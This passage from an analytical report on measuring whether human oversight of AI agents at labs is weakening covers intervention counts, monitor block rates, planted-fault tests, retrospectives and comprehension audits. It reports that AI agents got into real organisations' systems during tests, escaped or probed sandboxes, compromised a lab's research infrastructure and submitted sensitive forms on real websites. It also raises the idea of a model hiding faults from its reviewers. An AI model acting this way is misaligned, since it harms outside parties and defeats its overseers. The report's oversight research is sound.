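A lab can distinguish the three explanations by having someone reread a random sample of sessions, list the errors, and check which ones the user saw and which they acted on. The rereader will miss some errors too, so planted faults give a more reliable count.

### Interventions inside Anthropic and OpenAI

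Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. These figures favour the explanation that Claude improved, since its success rate would probably not have doubled if it had made as many errors as before and people had stopped noticing them.

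The two figures don't cover the same work, though. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded. The success rate is for the hardest level only, while the intervention figure appears to be an average over all sessions. People could have paid less attention to routine tasks without affecting the success rate.

A success rate judged from transcripts may also depend on how closely people paid attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Its AI judges looked for hard evidence such as passing tests, but they also treated a user's explicit approval as a sign of success and objections as a sign of trouble. An agent judged this way looks more successful when its user stops objecting. Anthropic may have judged its internal sessions differently, so this is a reason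 for caution about the doubling, not evidence that it is wrong.

It is also unclear what counted as an intervention. Across Claude Code's users, even experienced ones interrupt only about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. At that rate, 5.4 interruptions would take 60 turns, but a typical session has about four. Either Anthropic employees' sessions were far longer than usual, or the count included ordinary follow-up messages. If it included those, an engineer who learned to write fuller first requests would lower the count without supervising any less.

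In OpenAI's data from roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. This is good evidence that people were still steering long tasks. But the figure leaves out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine, and errors may be easiest to miss in those tasks.

The share of tasks with at least one intervention is also slow to fall when interventions decline. If interventions were spread over sessions at random, Anthropic's drop from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 would have lowered the share of sessions with at least one only from 99.5% to 96%.

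OpenAI's researchers also ask other people for help less often. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Interventions and escalations are probably falling because agents have become good at troubleshooting, as OpenAI's staff report. That is a gain, but the people who used to answer their colleagues' questions also learned from them which systems kept failing and what workarounds were in use. When an agent fixes a problem in a private session, nobody else may hear of it. A lab could keep some of that knowledge by having agents log each problem for the team that owns the system.

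### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupt in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Since users approve about 93% of the requests they see, giving up approvals may reduce oversight only slightly. A lab would report that oversight by its experienced engineers was decaying if it tracked only manual approvals, but improving if it tracked only interruptions.

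The comparison doesn't show that people become more watchful with practice. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually attentive from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In another 7% the user already had enough help, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. If Claude became faster and more concise, the number of interruptions could fall by up to 17% with no change in supervision. A lab should therefore record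 the reason for each interruption and track corrections separately.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A good question can prevent an error that a person would otherwise have to correct, so interruptions may fall because the agent consults people earlier. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Even so, a lab should worry more if questions and corrections both fall than if only corrections fall, because people would then have fewer chances of either kind to influence the work.

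### What should interventions be divided by?

Anthropic's average fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, but sessions can also get longer. The table combines Anthropic's two averages with invented figures for the length and number of sessions.

| Measure | August | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | −39% |
| Actions per session (invented) | 40 | 80 | +100% |
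| Interventions per 1,000 actions | 135 | 41 | −69% |
| Sessions per engineer per day (invented) | 5 | 10 | +100% |
| Interventions per engineer per day | 27 | 33 | +22% |

A typical Claude Code session has roughly forty actions, with about four turns and about ten actions per prompt. We don't know whether sessions at Anthropic doubled in length. Among all users, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. A doubling in session length is therefore plausible for the most ambitious work, but less so for everyday requests.

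Interventions per 1,000 actions are a better measure of how closely people steer an agent than interventions per engineer, because they show how much work the agent does between corrections. Interventions per engineer show how busy the supervisors are. In the example, each engineer intervenes more often than before and probably feels more involved, but people correct a much smaller share of the agents' actions.

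Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn might reverse the finding that experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic found that a prompt from a novice sets off about five actions and a prompt from an expert about 12. If new users resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, then new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, do so about once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, about once per 133. The match is loose because Anthropic rated expertise by how well people understood the task and experience by how many sessions they had completed, so a senior engineer trying the tool for the first time could be both an expert and a new user.

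Changes in the kind of work can also move the average. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Suppose people intervene eight times in a debugging session and three times in any other session. The average would fall from 4.65 to 3.95 interventions, or 15%, even if people supervised both kinds of session as before.

Human involvement also varies with task difficulty. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some form in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. A lab that gives its agents harder work may therefore see average involvement fall even if involvement in each type of task stays the same. It should compare tasks of the same kind, difficulty and potential for harm instead of relying on its overall average.

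### Blocked actions and escalated transcripts

Automated monitors stop agents far more often than a handful of people could follow. The journalist 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions agents made that month, and its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day.

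This rate depends on how often agents attempt something harmful, how much of that the monitor recognises, and how readily it blocks harmless actions. As 杨 points out, it is not the rate at which agents make errors or behave dangerously. If it halved next year, agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because it found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in pre-release tests.

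A steady rate isn't reassuring either if the amount of work is growing. If Anthropic's agents made two billion decisions a month and the monitors still blocked one in 47,000, there would be at least 42,000 blocks. If the monitors also missed the same proportion of harmful actions as before, twice as many would get through.

The rate can also change because the lab changes its monitoring. Anthropic wrote that it began a company-wide security effort because "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses" (quoted in Gizmodo), partly because its use of agents had outgrown its traditional approaches to access and monitoring. Extending monitors to uses where agents rarely do anything risky would lower the share of blocked actions.

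Adding a monitor can raise the number of interventions and escalations. Anthropic has since added one that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so blocks and alerts should rise even if agents behave exactly as before. To make trends easier to interpret, a lab could publish one series of counts for a fixed set of uses and monitors and another for everything it now covers.

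The number of escalations may also depend on how many transcripts people have time to read. Each week Anthropic's slower monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts, and people receive the 50 or so with the highest priority. If reading time sets that number, it will stay near 50 whether the agents behave better or worse.

A more useful measure would be how serious the lowest-ranked of those transcripts is. Suppose staff rate each one from 1 to 10, and the 50th rates a 3 in March but a 6 in June. In June, more cases of real concern probably fall just below the cut, where nobody reads them. Reading a random sample from below the cut would test this. Deliberate tests, which accounted for many of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 escalations, should be counted separately because a lab can change their number at will.

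### When fewer reports are a bad sign

Hazardous industries have long faced this ambiguity with near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. The chemical and nuclear industries found that a count can rise because people start reporting what they used to ignore, or fall once a high count brings extra inspections.

More reports are not always better, as the needless cards on the Deepwater Horizon showed. Labs need people to report serious events without fear of the consequences. In US aviation, pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A lab could similarly let engineers report a missed error or a careless approval to someone outside their own management.

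Labs have near misses too. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes and misconfigured sandboxes. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A lab that publishes such findings may look worse than one that never searched, even though it knows more about its own weaknesses.

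A lab can estimate how many near misses it is missing by comparing two separate sources of reports. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They mark the animals they catch, then count the marked ones in a second catch. In the invented example below, an automated monitor and the staff report near misses independently.

| Case | Found by the monitor | Reported by staff | In both | Share of the monitor's finds that staff reported | Estimated total |
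|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 60 | 40 | 24 | 40% | 100 |
| Second quarter, if agents behave better | 30 | 20 | 12 | 40% | 50 |
| Second quarter, if staff report less | 60 | 20 | 12 | 20% | 100 |

The estimated total is the monitor's count times the staff's count, divided by the overlap. In the first quarter, that is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. In both versions of the second quarter, staff reports halve and the overlap falls to 12, but the versions differ in the share of the monitor's finds that staff also reported. If staff still report 40% of what the monitor finds, there are probably fewer near misses. If they report only 20%, either they are noticing less or they have become reluctant to report.

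The calculation assumes that people are no more likely to notice an event the monitor finds than any other event. In practice, both people and the monitor will find the obvious events and miss the subtle ones, so the true total will usually be higher than the estimate. The trend in the share of events that staff report is still informative as long as the monitor stays the same.

### How long did a failure go unnoticed?

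Time to detection is how long it takes someone at the lab to recognise an event after it happens. It is worth measuring separately because it can grow while the number of interventions stays the same. An engineer who catches an error within a minute and one who catches it after a month each add one to the count, but after a month other work may depend on the error.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions. The shutdown is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to act on a serious finding. It doesn't show whether OpenAI found the problem quickly, because OpenAI's account includes the date of the shutdown but not when the compromise began.

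The dates are clearer for a series of incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The earliest incident dated from April.

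That incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, although Anthropic had the transcripts. For most of that time, probably nobody was looking for this kind of event. An incident at another company prompted the search, which might otherwise have started much later.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

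Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other incidents as severe as the four already known. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, because the second search covered far more transcripts and found all four known incidents again. It still depends on Claude's judgement, and people would have needed about 150,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

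The longest known delay rose from three months to seven because Anthropic looked harder. Like a count of near misses, average time to detection therefore gets worse when a lab searches better, because the search finds older cases that raise the average. Undetected events don't enter the average. A lab can reduce the problem by grouping incidents by the month they happened, reporting how many it found within, say, 30 days, and revising those figures whenever it finds an older case.

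The time taken to detect less serious events is worth tracking too, because these events happen more often and can reveal sooner that detection is slowing. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

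The people affected by such an action have to wait for the lab to notice it and then to tell them. A lab should record the two delays separately, because better monitoring shortens only the first. Anthropic publicly disclosed the three cybersecurity incidents six days after identifying them on 24 July, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing them.

Anthropic's new live monitor should cut detection time to almost nothing for the behaviour it recognises. The median delay may then look excellent while other behaviour still takes months to find. A lab should therefore report its longest delays alongside the median. It can also plant faults and time how long its staff and monitors take to find them, since it knows when each fault began and can count the ones that are missed.

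## How can a lab test whether its reviewers would still catch a fault?

A lab can test its reviewers by planting faults in the work they review, tracing faults found later back to their original review, or asking the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it. It needs such tests because routine records leave out the faults that reviewers missed, so they can't show what share of faults reviewers catch.

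### Why checking gets worse as automation improves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to industrial plant operators and pilots when a computer takes over the controls and they are left to watch it. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. They also monitor an automatic system poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" on a change requires no more attention than that.

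Bainbridge thought part of the task was impossible. A computer can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, so nobody can follow each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

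Researchers distinguish two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far, as when an engineer stops opening an agent's test results after months without a failure. Automation bias means accepting a system's output in place of one's own judgement, for example when an engineer notices an odd result but doesn't investigate it because the automated reviewer raised no concern.

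People also miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half of the searches, and 30% when one was present in 1% of them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people that compared searches with targets present 10% and 50% of the time.

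These experiments tested visual search. Reviewing code also takes reasoning about what a program will do, so the effect could be larger or smaller there. It is still worrying for a lab, because faults become rarer as agents improve.

When faults become rarer, fewer may get through even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's rates, people miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 searches when targets are common, and three of the ten when targets are rare. A lab whose agents improve could therefore become safer while its reviewers get worse at catching faults. The danger is a fault that doesn't become rarer with the rest, such as one that a misaligned model hides on purpose. A reviewer's chance of catching it would fall from 93% to 70%.

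*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect, and that studies have found mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces it. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that a minimum review time or a second reviewer will solve the problem.

Accountability looks more promising. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But in a study that Becker and colleagues cite, filming people as they searched helped them find more targets overall but did not narrow the gap in detection between rare and common ones.

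### Planting known faults

Airports already test their staff with planted faults. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns that it was a test, and the machine records whether she found the item. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). US airports check the scores monthly and also send low scorers for training, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016).

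Someone outside the reviewing team should run the test. She chooses a type of fault that a particular check ought to catch, preferably one that has caused trouble before, such as a stray debugging flag. She puts a harmless version into a copy of a real change and sends the copy through the ordinary queue, blocked from merging whatever the reviewer decides. She records who caught the fault, if anyone, and promptly tells the reviewer about it. Reviewers should know that the lab plants faults, but not where.

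If the automated reviewer flags the fault first, the result is weak evidence of whether the human reviewer would have caught it alone. The lab could hide the automated comments on some planted changes to measure the human reviewers alone, and leave them visible on others to measure human and automated review together.

Planted faults may also improve people's performance. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that detection rates rose at airports that had adopted image projection, relative to airports without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Outsiders can't easily check this because the US performance data are secret. In 2017 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told GAO that the system kept screeners vigilant but provided little information that could improve their training.

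The experiments by Becker and colleagues give clearer evidence. In one, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, with a target present in 20% of searches. When the researchers mixed 50 searches with planted targets into 150 ordinary ones, the share with a target rose to 40%. They told the students about each planted target after they answered. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.0% without the planted ones.

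However, the improvement depended on the type of target. In an experiment with 160 students, some had only one of the two targets planted in their searches. They got better at finding that target but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people tended to look first at shapes resembling a target when it appeared in most of the planted searches.

If a lab mostly plants security holes, its reviewers may become good at finding security holes, and the measured catch rate will then overstate how well they find other faults, such as errors in training data. The lab should plant many types of fault and use some of them only rarely. A much higher catch rate for the familiar types than for the rare ones would show that reviewers had learned to find the types they were usually tested on.

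### Realism, trust and honest scoring

Reviewers may also learn to recognise a planted fault by signs unrelated to the fault itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the item was oddly positioned or because no attacker would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 8% of the images unrealistic when the item was in a closed bag, and 65% when it was on loose belongings in a tray.

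Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. The researchers think such scores probably overstate detection of real threats, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected images also do well on a separate certification test. A lab should likewise give more weight to changes in its catch rate than to the rate itself, as long as the planted faults stay equally difficult.

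Reviewers could recognize a planted fault in code from an unusual account name, a suspiciously small change, or a style that differs from that of the lab's current agents. The lab can test for this by asking reviewers to guess which changes in a mixed set contain planted faults before they look for the faults. If they guess better than chance, the faults need to be better disguised.

Bainbridge raised an early objection to this kind of test, arguing that it would be a mistake to artificially increase a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Unnecessary distrust can hurt performance. In one study she cites, operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Telling reviewers promptly that a person planted the fault should limit the damage, since they can then disregard it when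 judging the agent.

Reviewers may also start refusing sound changes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but their simple task produced so few false alarms that it was a weak test of this effect. A lab should therefore count mistaken refusals as well as catches.

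The people who run the tests can also distort the results. In about 6,500 tests a year, TSA had local role players carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results were unreliable and that pass rates probably overstated screeners' performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. GAO found that airports had submitted incomplete image projection results in every year from 2009 to 2014. A lab could avoid both problems by logging every planted fault centrally before the review begins and having an outsider repeat some of the tests.

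### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there was none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (80% power). If *a* is the earlier catch rate, *b* the later one and *m* their average, the number of planted faults it needs in each period is

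*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.7, the first term is 1.96 × √0.42, or 1.27, and the second is 0.84 × √0.40, or 0.53. Their sum is 1.80. Squaring it and dividing by 0.2² gives just over 81, so the lab needs 82 planted faults before the suspected decline and 82 after it.

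| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted faults needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% | 294 |
| 60% | 82 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 40% | 23 |

Planted faults can therefore reveal a collapse much faster than a gradual decline. If a lab only wants to detect a decline, it can use a one-sided test, which reduces the required number from 82 to 64. The calculation assumes that results are independent, so the lab should spread the faults over many reviewers. If it wants a separate answer for each team or level of risk, it needs the full number of faults for each.

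The invented team from earlier has five reviewers who together spend 50 hours a week on 250 changes. Over a 13-week quarter, 82 planted faults would add about 2.5% to the 3,250 changes they receive. Reading the planted changes closely, at half an hour each, would take 41 of the team's 650 hours. If each fault also takes an hour to prepare, the test would take 123 hours a quarter in total. That much time is reasonable for training code but hard to justify for throwaway scripts.

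Planting faults might not be enough to keep reviewers alert, though. If 1% of the ordinary changes are faulty, the planted ones raise the share of faulty changes only to about 3.5%. The students in the eye-tracking experiment saw a far larger increase, so a lab that plants just enough faults to measure its catch rate shouldn't count on them to improve that rate.

Faults that people invent may also differ from those an uncooperative model would introduce, so Chan and colleagues propose separately testing whether oversight systems would catch an AI instructed to subvert the research.

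### Tracing escaped defects back to their review

Studying real faults avoids the problem of making test faults realistic. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a lab randomly samples its AI-generated work and records the defects people find in it. The sample would include pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the lab would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, how serious each defect was, and whether people found the defect during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use.

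The lab then compares the share of defective work, and the time to discovery, across levels of review. This comparison can mislead if reviewers read risky work more closely, as they should. In the invented example below, close reading halves the defect rate at each level of risk.

| Changes | Closely read | Defects found later | Skimmed | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 12 (3%) | 100 | 6 (6%) |
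| Low-risk | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 13 (2.6%) | 1,000 | 24 (2.4%) |

Overall, the closely read changes look slightly worse because most of them were high-risk. A manager who saw only the bottom row might conclude that close reading is a waste of time, so the lab should compare changes of similar risk. As with time to detection, it should also allow each month's changes the same number of weeks for defects to surface.

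A lab can also use a retrospective to examine individual failures, which a catch rate doesn't explain. For each serious defect, someone outside the team can check whether the fault was visible in the change, whether the reviewer opened the relevant file, and whether she knew enough to recognise it. If the fault was visible and the reviewer spent ten seconds on the change, the lab has a workload or attention problem. If she studied the change for an hour and still missed the fault, she may have needed better tools or more expertise.

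This measure takes the most effort of the oversight measures that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. Specialists may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and much work is written partly by humans and partly by AI. Existing tests may also be better at exposing human mistakes than AI ones, which would make AI work look cleaner than it is. Bodkin and colleagues add that retrospectives are lagging indicators and don't specify when automation has gone too far.

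A retrospective, like a count of reversions, includes only faults that somebody eventually finds. Having a second reader re-examine a random sample of approved work, as described for acceptance rates, reduces this problem, but how much depends on that reader's skill.

### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to how the lab trains models, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits (individual saved edits to a codebase) spread over many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI wrote.

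The auditors first learn the lab's systems and follow its work. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of thin review, such as the falling comment rates seen in open-source projects. They study the code, results and records before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting soon enough that the team has no time to learn what it didn't already know. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

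The standard varies with the subject. Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and the process they followed, including why they made changes. They need to know the findings and their analysis well. They don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. No single person has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

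| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team shows acceptable understanding of everything examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | Gaps in a less critical part, or gaps left by a recent departure | A deadline for closing the gaps and a follow-up audit |
| Failure | A critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | No release, internal or external, of systems that depend on the work until the team fixes the problem |

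A unit that failed repeatedly, or failed in a critical system, would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. It could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. If the board didn't meet in time, the work would go on hold.

The proposal illustrates what auditors look for with a fictional case, which a Claude model drafted and the researchers edited. Agents wrote about 70% of a program that runs experiments, scores the results and passes the best model to other teams. Someone had reviewed every pull request, and the automated tests passed. The team lead explained the design well, but when an auditor asked what happened to runs that stopped early, he said the program excluded them. It actually gave them the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knew whether that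 had ever happened, and the team failed the audit.

In a second fictional case, an engineer repeated a test after one score moved by six points. She couldn't identify the cause, and her reason for discarding the first result was weak. Her team still passed the audit because she knew what she had done and what remained unexplained. The audit tests understanding, so a pass doesn't certify that the research is sound.

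### How many audits, and would they work?

If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that audits of *n* randomly chosen contributions find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many audits a lab needs.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
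| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions would fail, nine audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure and 17 give 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If auditors recognised only half, they would need 18 audits for a 90% chance.

Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are. With 17 audits, a lab has a 58% chance of finding at least one even if only 5% of contributions would fail. The lab would need about 100 audits in each period to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 25% at the same significance and power as before. Audits are therefore better at exposing a widespread loss of understanding than at tracking a trend, unless the lab also counts the minor gaps that auditors note in work that passes.

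The tiered standard is a good answer to the objection that everybody would fail because nobody fully understands modern AI models. People can explain their code and experiments without explaining every behaviour of a model. Short notice and follow-up questions make it harder for people to cram or recite answers that an AI prepared for them, and the team in the first fictional case failed on a follow-up question. Some cramming may even do good, if people start to study their work before they approve it in case auditors call.

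Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using external auditors whom the lab does not choose, supervised by a board. To keep labs from scapegoating individual engineers, they also make responsibility collective and forbid disciplinary action over a failed audit. That protection may be hard to maintain, because a team whose failure delays a major release will face consequences regardless of the rules.

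Bodkin and colleagues argue that even if AI reviewers are good, people should keep understanding the work until there is a strong case that AI oversight is safe without human understanding. This precaution is reasonable for systems that shape the next model, but less compelling for low-risk tools, where a lab may sensibly accept work that nobody has studied.

The biggest weakness is that Bodkin and colleagues report no pilot at any lab. They propose one with 22 audits over three months, which would take two external auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab's staff about 150, excluding the time to train the auditors and set up their access. It would test whether auditors agree with one another at least 90% of the time. But if it found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits had missed them. A lab could help to settle this by secretly sending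 some auditors a team that had read only an AI summary of the contribution. If the auditors passed that team, the test would be too easy.

### What each test detects, and how early

| Test | What it detects | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Reviewers missing known types of fault | Weeks to months after review weakens, depending on the size of the fall | Types of fault that nobody planted |
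| Retrospectives | Real defects that passed review, and how | After someone discovers the defects | Defects that nobody discovers |
| Comprehension audits | Work that nobody responsible for it understands | Possibly before any serious fault escapes | Careless review by people who do understand the work |

Comprehension audits could give the earliest warning, because a team can stop understanding a system before that system causes trouble. But a lab would have to test the assumption that teams that understand a system better catch more of its faults. It could compare the catch rates of teams that pass audits comfortably with those of teams whose audits reveal gaps in understanding.

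Planted faults measure the catch rate most directly, and a lab can start with a few dozen in its riskiest code without waiting for outside auditors. Retrospectives give the slowest warning, but they can reveal types of fault that nobody thought to plant. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faults but serious defects of another type keep escaping, the lab should add that type to the test before relying on the 90% figure.

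## Which organisational changes come before the numbers move?

An organisation can loosen a safeguard through a series of small decisions, each reasonable at the time, long before the safeguard's catch rate falls or an accident happens. Safety researchers call this drift. At a frontier lab, managers might waive reviews when a deadline is close, or let agents keep permissions they needed only for one urgent job. A lab can count such changes as they happen. Nobody seems to have shown that any of them predicts a falling catch rate inside a lab, so the case for counting them rests mainly on how drift has happened elsewhere.

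### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of that joint and described what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from their own standards because nothing terrible has followed.

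The shuttle's original design allowed for no hot-gas damage to the O-rings, but gas damaged one on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the ring had a margin of safety and a second ring behind it, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Shuttles kept landing safely despite more ring damage, so engineers began to expect some damage and to ask whether it was worse than before. In 1985, after unusually bad damage, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves a problem. It then waived the constraint for every flight through Challenger's last.

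The evening before that launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's own managers overruled their engineers. Vaughan concluded that four years of properly documented decisions had already made the damage acceptable. She also concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, so an auditor looking for broken rules would have found little.

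The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, why such decisions tend to go in one direction. Managers try to cut costs, and staff try to reduce effort. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safety, which is harder to see than a budget or a long working day. It is especially hard to see when several checks protect against the same hazard, because people can skip one without consequences as long as the others hold.

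The imaginary storage tank with three barriers shows how misleading this can be. If the site switches off one barrier, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. The site still has an 82% chance of getting through the next year without an accident, which would make the barrier seem unnecessary.

Trust in agents grows in a similar way. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Many described starting with simple tasks and handing over harder ones as Claude succeeded. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

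Claude was improving over those months, so more trust was probably justified. But trust would also grow if people didn't see the failures, and a flaw in training code can go unnoticed for months.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission compared O-ring damage with temperature on all the earlier flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. The engineers who argued against the launch had the data for this comparison, but the pre-launch discussion focused on the flights with damage. Temperatures on those flights ranged from 12°C to 24°C, which made temperature look unimportant.

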